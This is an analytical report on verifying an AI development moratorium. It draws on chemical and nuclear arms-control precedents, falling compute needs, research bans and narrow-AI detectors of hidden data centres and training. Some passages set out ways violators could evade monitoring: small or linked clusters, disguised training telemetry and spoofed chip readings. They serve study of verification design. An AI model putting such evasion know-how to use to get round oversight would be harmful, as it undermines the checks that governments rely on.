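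Syria shows how a government can deceive inspectors who are already in the country. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad's forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons. The inspectors had noticed that the declaration was incomplete and raised 26 issues from 2014 onwards, but 19 were still unresolved in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

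Physical proof came only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government cooperated. In May 2026, an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the August 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to a United Nations briefing. The organisation has information on more than 100 suspect locations besides the 26 that Syria declared, and by May it had visited just over 20. At one site, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could account for them. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported the first destruction of Syrian munitions since 2014.

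Such delays in detection would defeat an AI moratorium. A secret nuclear programme usually needs years to produce a weapon, so the world could still respond even if the IAEA missed it for a long time. But a thousand hidden H100s would reach MIRI's training limit in a month. The Assad government's deception lasted more than eleven years, which is longer than many proposed pauses.

### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

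Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection, to a site it suspects, even if the site was never declared. No member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection of Syria after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that governments hold back from such requests when a great power backs the suspected violator. Member states have instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions, in Syria and elsewhere.

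Institutions run nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the Alva Myrdal data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues see this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases. But the data describe treaty provisions, and the OPCW's experience shows that governments can leave such a provision unused for decades.

A request might also be slow to carry out. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Twenty had not given usable information about visas.

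Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty organisation in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, without anyone having to make an accusation. Genuine equipment faults would cause many of these inspections, which could be an advantage, because a routine visit implies no accusation. The trigger needs data, so it would work best at declared sites, where inspectors already have access. Detecting hidden sites would depend on sources such as power-grid records.

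### The espionage objection

The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for decades because it expected the inspectors to be spies, according to The American Conservative. The fear is reasonable, because inspections that reassure one side can also reveal the other's vulnerabilities. Daley cites research in which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare.

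Past agreements limited what inspectors could see. At Votkinsk, they checked the missiles without entering the factory. Baker points out that the two superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Baker argues from this evidence that AI inspections could become acceptable if engineers developed a way to check chips without exposing the data on them.

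Daley is more doubtful, because even aggregate records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its computing bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected government would therefore restrict access, which would make the other side less certain and lead it to demand more. That demand would in turn increase the inspected government's fear of exposing its secrets. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the inspected party must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that filterability works against a determined state.

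The arms control record supports Baker on locations and head counts, which governments have disclosed before, but it is less reassuring about the contents of a data centre. An inspector who learns the length of a missile's second stage cannot build the missile from it, but someone who copies a model's weights has the model. Inspectors could also recognise an SS-20 from the outside, which they cannot do with a banned training run. Any human inspection of the work itself would need something like the sealed computer room, with inspectors guarding and testing the equipment instead of reading the data.

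### What carries over to AI

Of the methods used in arms control, counting hardware is the easiest to apply to AI. Inspectors can compare chips with a declared inventory much as the IAEA compares nuclear material with a country's accounts, although chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. The number of sites is manageable if inspections cover only large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has at most about as many data centres above 10 MW as the IAEA has facilities to inspect. There are roughly eight to 23 times as many data centres above 0.1 MW as there are IAEA-inspected facilities.

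Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching workers cut it up, but watching someone delete a model is not enough, because other copies may remain. Inspections can therefore help prevent a banned model from being trained, but they are of little use once copies exist.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that civilian use makes AI harder to inspect, since chip clusters, unlike sarin, have many peaceful uses. The contrast is real, but chlorine has ordinary uses too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by banning any chemical that someone intends as a weapon. AI inspectors would have the harder task of determining what a model can do, unless the treaty regulated only something they can count. This is a strong reason to write the rules in terms of compute, even though compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

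Recruiting inspectors would be difficult because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits most inspectors to seven years of service and has had to start rehiring former inspectors to recover lost expertise. Inspection procedures would also need frequent revision, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons.

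Funding matters more the longer an agreement lasts. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that its director-general said operations would pause in December. Governments could fund a temporary halt by paying several years' contributions in advance, but they would have to keep funding a permanent ban long after the original alarm had faded.

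Arms control also suggests how to begin verifying an AI moratorium. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Rivals have also developed methods together before agreeing on limits. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet specialists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. Another group of scientists spent two decades, probably longer than AI negotiators will have, developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system.

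*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, examines how the United States and China could cooperate on AI verification. It draws on past cooperation and considers how to turn broad goals for governing AI into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods described so far, human inspection fits most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and network taps or secure chips under infrastructure. The paper is meant to support dialogue between the two countries and does not offer a finished inspection regime. Shih, Song and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement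 of public authorities and industry.

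## Small training runs, research bans and falling compute needs

Inspectors, satellites and chip registries work best against large amounts of hardware, but the amount a violator needs is shrinking as algorithms improve. A treaty that fixes the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year.

### How fast the requirement is falling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, they measured how much capability rises with compute. They then estimated how much frontier models had improved beyond what their extra compute explained. This additional improvement came to 0.297 points a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) was worth 0.168 points. The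 compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very uncertain. It is 4, 5 or 20 depending on which Llama family the second number comes from, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites another estimate of about threefold, based on how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

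Anthropic has since published evidence from its own training runs, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared with OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal would not have stopped any of those models, though both would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP.

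Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

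### What a fixed threshold would allow

A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest MIRI would leave unmonitored, can perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then about 2.6 years from now, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take only 10²². An unmonitored cluster could then reach that capability in about 18 days, whereas today it takes a thousand H100s a month.

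The table shows how much depends on the rate. It assumes no improvement in the chips themselves.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| None | Never | 10²⁴ | 5 years |

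Nobody has shown that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today is dangerous. MIRI set its limit low on purpose, and at least some of the best current models take around a hundred times as much compute to train. A capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would come within reach of an 18-day run on the same small cluster in about five years if compute needs fell sixfold a year, or in more than eight if they fell threefold.

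Users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the Anthropic figures weaken the case for compute-based agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for most such proposals. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that the figures cover only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov is right that the figures do not settle the question, but they do make hidden sites more worrying, since 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

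### Whether progress would continue during a halt

The 2.6-year figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under a ban and that the improvements work as well in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues made the second assumption because they had too little data to test it.

There is evidence that algorithmic progress has reduced compute needs much less for small training runs than for large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the progress they could reconstruct at large scales came from two changes that help more as training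 runs grow: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

A hundredfold gain over those 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, which is why the table includes that rate. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a run of 10²² FLOP is far bigger, so the rate that matters for MIRI's thresholds could be well above 1.5-fold a year.

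Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small for companies that compare each model with the previous year's. In an example with invented numbers, an apparent threefold gain shrinks only to 2.5-fold when compute stays fixed. But that argument concerns developers near the frontier, and a violator with 16 chips would be working at perhaps a ten-thousandth of their scale.

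Whether progress continues at all depends partly on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a halt cut research compute tenfold and everyone kept working, algorithmic progress would slow to about 35% of its former pace, so a sixfold yearly gain would become 1.9-fold. If AI systems did the research on the same chips, labour would also fall tenfold, and the gain would be only 1.2-fold. A limit on chips therefore slows algorithmic research considerably but does not stop it, and the MIRI thresholds do not limit the number of experiments below 10²² FLOP.

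The recent trend may also be faster than the sixfold estimate. According to Radar Digital, the independent evaluator METR assessed that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, and researchers disagree about why.

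### Many small sites

A violator could also stay under the limit at each site and link the sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s each would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. If linking them caused no slowdown, the clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

The links between sites slow training down. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange their updates to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before it shares its results.

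An early demonstration was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect finished training in November 2024 on about a trillion tokens. The run used eight-H100 machines on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the level at which MIRI would require approval and about a seventeenth of the level it would ban. No single machine had enough chips to break the 16-chip rule.

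Better distributed training would also weaken controls at declared sites. One proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips so that they can run existing models but cannot train a large one together. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on the MIRI draft, Aaron Scher leaves open whether this would still work if people get better at training over slow links.

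### Models that are already public

Training from scratch is often unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download their weights. A violator who starts from one of them needs compute only for the improvements.

The improvement from post-training can be large. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's figures for three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The comparison is rough because the companies used different data and test settings. Still, a treaty that counted only pretraining would leave out much of what makes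 a model capable.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is another shortcut. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute in the final run understates the total used to produce them. A project with access to a strong legal model could therefore progress faster than the estimate implies.

Governments can forbid new releases, as Plan A would for advanced models, but they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The later an agreement is signed, the better the models already in circulation would be.

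### Lowering the threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 in about 19 months. If they became three times more efficient, it would have to do so in two and a half years. The rule would then cover workstations and later gaming computers, long after satellites had stopped being useful for finding violators.

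Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

Anthropic suggests relying less on compute. It would test a model's final capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring, and estimate how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to laboratories' internal processes. This would catch an efficiently trained model at a company that lets evaluators in, but not one trained on an undeclared cluster.

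### What the MIRI agreement would ban

If the threshold cannot fall forever, the other option is to stop the algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues want this partly because steady progress weakens the threshold, but they give two other reasons. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate, and another jump could come with little warning. Second, an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's.

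Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better AI chips, better ways of making them, and distributed training that would allow development outside monitored facilities. A Research Controls division would sort the restricted work into "Controlled", which governments monitor, and "Banned". Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host banned research, or supply tools for it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal and be encouraged.

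An imperfect research ban can still help. Cutting algorithmic progress by about three-quarters would turn a sixfold yearly gain into a 1.5-fold one and delay the 10²² FLOP problem from 2.6 years to 11. That would be enough for a five- or ten-year halt, but a permanent ban would need to keep progress near zero for as long as it lasted.

### Telling banned work from permitted work

A researcher at an AI company who tries to train a general model with less compute would know that the work is banned. Applied research raises harder cases. The transformer, for example, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation, a specific application of the kind Article VIII encourages. Under that article, the transformer's inventors could have begun legally and discovered only later that their method advanced general AI.

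The draft would let researchers ask the Research Controls division for a ruling and have each government set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The division could also change its definitions as the field changed. This resembles nuclear secrecy in the United States, where officials routinely decide whether a piece of information is restricted. But the draft's approach relies on researchers recognising what they have found and then giving up the chance to publish it.

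Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which drafts rules for limiting how much compute companies use to improve AI. They consider the boundaries too fuzzy for an exact classification and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a compute budget, but a research ban cannot ignore these activities, because an idea that takes little compute to test may undermine the threshold.

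Monitored training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be limited to approved methods, perhaps from a published list, which would give inspectors one objective check. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX sets out how governments would verify the ban. Each government would create or empower an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and to penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. The Research Controls division would monitor these people's employment. Both countries would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The version of the treaty published with the book If Anyone Builds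 It also calls for monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

Scher compares the auditors to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. If an AI company claimed to have stopped frontier training and to be working only on products, auditors on site would check the claim.

The plan depends on the number of important researchers being small. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in papers and announcements for six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant compute budget to build a frontier model.

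Keeping track of 5,000 people is feasible, and if 150 of the best left their jobs for unexplained government work, somebody would probably notice. The numbers grow quickly beyond that core. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A violator with several years could train people who had never appeared on any list, so monitoring under a long ban would have to cover new graduates as well as today's experts.

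Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. AI researchers would be much more expensive, but there are so few top researchers that the total cost would be small compared with the value of the AI industry.

Scher nevertheless describes verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points and calls the list of methods a "kitchen sink approach". Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

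Automation makes a research ban harder to enforce. Scher's optimism about numbers holds only while humans do most of the research, and by late 2026 this was becoming less true. According to Tadepalli, METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, while Tadepalli's own estimate is below half. On either estimate, watching people is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to detect banned research done with permitted models, which is harder than spotting a large training run.

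### What secrecy has achieved before

The closest precedent for restricting ideas is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen came up with it. Lawyers call this "born secret".

Despite American secrecy, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb with help from spies and tested it in 1949, four years after the first American test. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium was a more lasting obstacle than secrecy, because producing either takes large industrial plants.

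An AI moratorium would restrict chips much as nuclear controls restrict uranium. But new discoveries cut the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given capability several-fold every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall this way. A moratorium would therefore have to rely more on keeping research secret than nuclear controls did.

Cryptography is a less encouraging example. The US government treated encryption as a military export until 1996 and placed hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents over the decades, yet strong encryption is now in ordinary phones and browsers. Encryption software is easy to copy, and companies had good commercial reasons to use it. The same is true of AI methods. Biologists were more successful in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to voluntary rules against certain genetic experiments. But they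 were restraining themselves, in a young field with little money at stake.

AI companies already keep methods from one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A treaty could build on this practice. But inspectors must know a banned method to recognise it, so verifying the ban would spread some of the knowledge the ban is meant to contain.

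Plan A accepts that ideas will spread and relies on controlling the chips. backslashN's objection is strongest against this approach, because published algorithms help a hidden project as much as a legal one. Another participant in that discussion concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its designers assumed.

### Surveillance and free speech

Civil-liberties objections become much stronger as enforcement moves from large data centres to people and small computers. A ban on teaching and publishing certain mathematics restricts speech directly. In the United States it would face a First Amendment challenge, and the courts have never settled how far such restrictions can go. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A 1990s case in which courts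 treated computer code as protected speech also ended without a binding precedent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that monitoring computers would also give governments the technical means to see nearly everything people do with AI. If businesses and political campaigns rely on AI advice, that would cover most of public and private life. Plan A reserves some computing for services that keep no record of users' conversations, but caps it at 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 100 billion for services without that guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one at home.

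One of the planners replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that Plan A would still work without the open-weight ban and with a much larger private share. The planner also conceded that the two governments could adopt the plan and then drop its privacy protections. Taps that record only hashes would reduce the danger from foreign inspectors, but would do less against a government that can order its own companies to hand over the data.

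Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their agreement is authoritarian by arguing that, without a halt, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, and that this concentration of power might be permanent. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would limit abuse.

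This reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely soon. Someone who doubts that would see a definite loss of liberty set against a speculative danger. A better argument is that the draft restricts the work of a few thousand specialists so that governments won't need to monitor everyone's computer. That bargain is defensible as long as the research ban works. If algorithms kept improving anyway, governments would have to either search private computers or let the moratorium fail, and they would be more likely to face that choice the longer the moratorium had to last.

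## Using narrow AI to search for violations

A monitoring body would collect far more data than its staff could read. If it took nine readings a second from each of a million AI chips, it would receive about 780 billion a day. It would also have satellite images, customs declarations, electricity records and camera footage. Almost all of this data would show people obeying the rules.

Narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task, could sort the material so that human analysts start with the most suspicious cases. The MIRI draft allows such systems, and the models described below are much smaller than those it restricts. Governments could therefore keep improving these systems even under a permanent ban.

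### Training a model to recognise one thing

To build a detector for data centres, engineers collect images and label each one by whether it shows a data centre. They train the model until its answers match most of the labels, then test it on images they had set aside. The test measures sensitivity, which is the share of real data centres that the model flags, and specificity, which is the share of other buildings that it does not flag.

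The model gives each building a score. Analysts can investigate every building above a chosen score, or start with the highest-scoring buildings and work down until they run out of time. A lower cut-off finds more violations but produces more false alarms.

First versions of detectors often make odd mistakes. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a model for finding poultry farms that at first also flagged solar farms, because both form long rows. The labelled images dated from 2014 to 2016, when there were few solar farms, so the developer had to add newer solar farms as examples of what to ignore. Isolated big shops, stretches of motorway and some pig farms also caused false alarms. A data-centre detector would similarly go out of date as companies changed how they cool their chips.

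Models of this kind can search the whole world. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines from satellite images taken in the second quarter of 2024. It uses labelled examples from OpenStreetMap, a map edited by volunteers, and a second, simpler model to filter out false positives. It reports that this filtering takes a lot of labour, even though nobody was trying to hide the turbines.

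### Detectors for data centres and nuclear sites

The test most relevant to an AI moratorium used Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on this result, list the capacities of those four (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW) but not the total sample size or the false-alarm rate.

A perfect score is hard to interpret without the sample size. If there were 30 large sites, for example, a detector that misses nearly one in ten would still have a 5% chance of finding them all. The evidence on small sites is also limited, because a detector that recognises half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

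Researchers have also trained models on images of nuclear sites. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, combined images of well-known nuclear complexes with a public dataset to train an attention U-Net, a neural network that classifies each pixel as part of a structure or not. On images of nuclear facilities from various sources, the model detected most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. This could save analysts a lot of time studying a suspect site, but finding an unknown site is harder.

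The IAEA has experience using such tools in inspections. It acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017 (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, 2024). Comparing two images of the same site shows what has changed, and analysts can check the changes against the country's declaration. The agency also continuously collects web pages for analysts to review, and has built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle.

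Parada and colleagues at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory consider image processing and document management two of the more achievable near-term uses of AI. They also think AI could reduce the time analysts spend on surveillance video, and recommend using it as a second opinion alongside expert analysis. They give no accuracy figures or count of violations found. The IAEA's experience therefore shows that an inspectorate can use these tools in its work, but not how well they find secret sites.

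### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity screens a million buildings, of which five are hidden data centres. On average, it flags 4.5 of the hidden data centres and 0.1% of the other buildings, or about 1,000. Only about one flagged building in 223 is a hidden data centre.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. The table assumes that this check keeps 80% of the hidden sites the first model flagged. It clears 99% of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first model's, but only 90% in the last row, where some of the same buildings cause errors in both checks.

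| Checks | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| With an independent second check | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| With a second check that shares some errors | 3.6 | 100 | 3.5% |

An independent second check leaves analysts with about 14 buildings to investigate, which is manageable. But the two checks together miss an average of 1.4 of the five hidden sites, compared with 0.5 for the first model alone.

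Thermal imaging is one option for the second check. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. Thermal imaging could therefore clear an office block that switches off its large chillers at night, but not a cold store, which also needs constant cooling. They also doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from ordinary ones, so investigators would need other evidence to clear thousands of legitimate data centres.

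A simple rule shows how much each independent piece of evidence adds:

odds after a check = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate).

In the example, the odds that a given building is a hidden site start at about 1 to 200,000. A flag from the first model multiplies the odds by 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001), and a positive second check multiplies them by 80 (0.8 ÷ 0.01). This brings them to 0.36 to 1, the 26% chance shown in the table. A third clue that is ten times as common at hidden sites as at innocent ones would raise the chance to 78%.

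The work would also become easier over time. Once analysts had cleared existing buildings, they could concentrate on new construction and changes to existing sites. The first search would therefore take the most effort, and that effort would be more worthwhile in a long moratorium than in a short one. Analysts would still have to recheck some cleared buildings, because a violator could move chips into one.

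### Joining purchases, permits and payments

Banks look for money laundering by combining records that seem harmless on their own. Their software links accounts that share an owner or address, scores unusual patterns and passes the most suspicious cases to investigators.

Some advocates of AI monitoring want to copy this method by linking company registers, import records, building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and satellite images. A new company that leases a warehouse is unremarkable on its own, but an analyst should take a closer look if the company's director also owns a firm that imports large chillers and someone has requested a 10 MW grid connection for the warehouse.

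Parts of such a system already exist. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their computing capacity with the help of permits and company disclosures. Financial monitoring has received less attention. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include financial intelligence.

Linked records would work better against private smugglers than against governments. A government with a secret programme controls its own customs service, land registry and utilities, so it can falsify or withhold their records. The linked records would also reveal a great deal about innocent companies, and the parties would have to agree on who could search them and for what purpose.

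### Recognising training from chip readings

At declared data centres, a classifier could look for chips that are training when the operator says they are only answering users' requests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes one such classifier, a random forest that combines the results of 400 decision trees. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second, including power draw, temperature and how busy the processor is. None of these readings gives access to the model running on the chip or its data.

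The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The runs covered training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier judged 30 seconds of readings at a time and was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not trained on. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training work.

Training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it. Rahman and Tajdari cite Patel and colleagues (2023), who found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference in Microsoft's data centres.

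Rahman and Tajdari also tested what happens when operators try to hide the work. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier in response. To simulate an unfamiliar trick, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but was below 90% for five families. When disguised training ran on several chips, the classifier detected it at least 99.6% of the time. That is encouraging because a banned run would need many chips, but the largest tests used only eight.

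A false-alarm rate of 3% is too high for inspectors to act on individual flags. At an honest site with 100,000 chips doing inference, the classifier would flag about 3,060 at any moment. A hidden training run on 1,000 of those chips would raise the number to about 4,020. Inspectors would notice such an increase over a month if the number of false alarms were otherwise steady. But if some permitted work resembled training, a change in customers' workloads could cause the same increase.

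The classifier detects training but not whether the training is legal. It would therefore be most useful under a strict halt, at sites licensed only for inference, and much less useful under Plan A, which lets large training runs continue.

The method also depends on genuine readings. An operator who controls a chip's software could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant sensors, signed data and protected monitoring software. They leave the design of that hardware to others. They tested only Nvidia chips, so the method's accuracy on Huawei chips is unknown.

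### Monitoring nuclear weapons without inspectors

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, proposes using satellites and algorithms to replace nuclear inspections that Russia no longer accepts. The plan would preserve the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which was due to expire in February 2026.

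Radar satellites would watch air bases in all weather, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct higher-resolution optical satellites to read codes painted on the aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrate the first step with 2020 radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base.

They call the approach "cooperative technical means" because the country under observation helps. Besides marking its aircraft, it would open missile silos at agreed times so that satellites could look inside. Remote monitoring has some value even without this help. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

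The parties to an AI moratorium could cooperate in a similar way to reduce false alarms. They could register cold stores, cryptocurrency mines and other buildings that resemble data centres, and explain unusual construction before anyone asked. Chips would be much harder to count than bombers parked in the open, because they are kept indoors. Even for missiles, satellites could establish only the maximum number of warheads, since they cannot distinguish a real one from a decoy.

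### The biological weapons proposal

In a September 2025 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Trump promised that the United States would lead efforts to uphold the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, with the help of an AI verification system that "everyone can trust".

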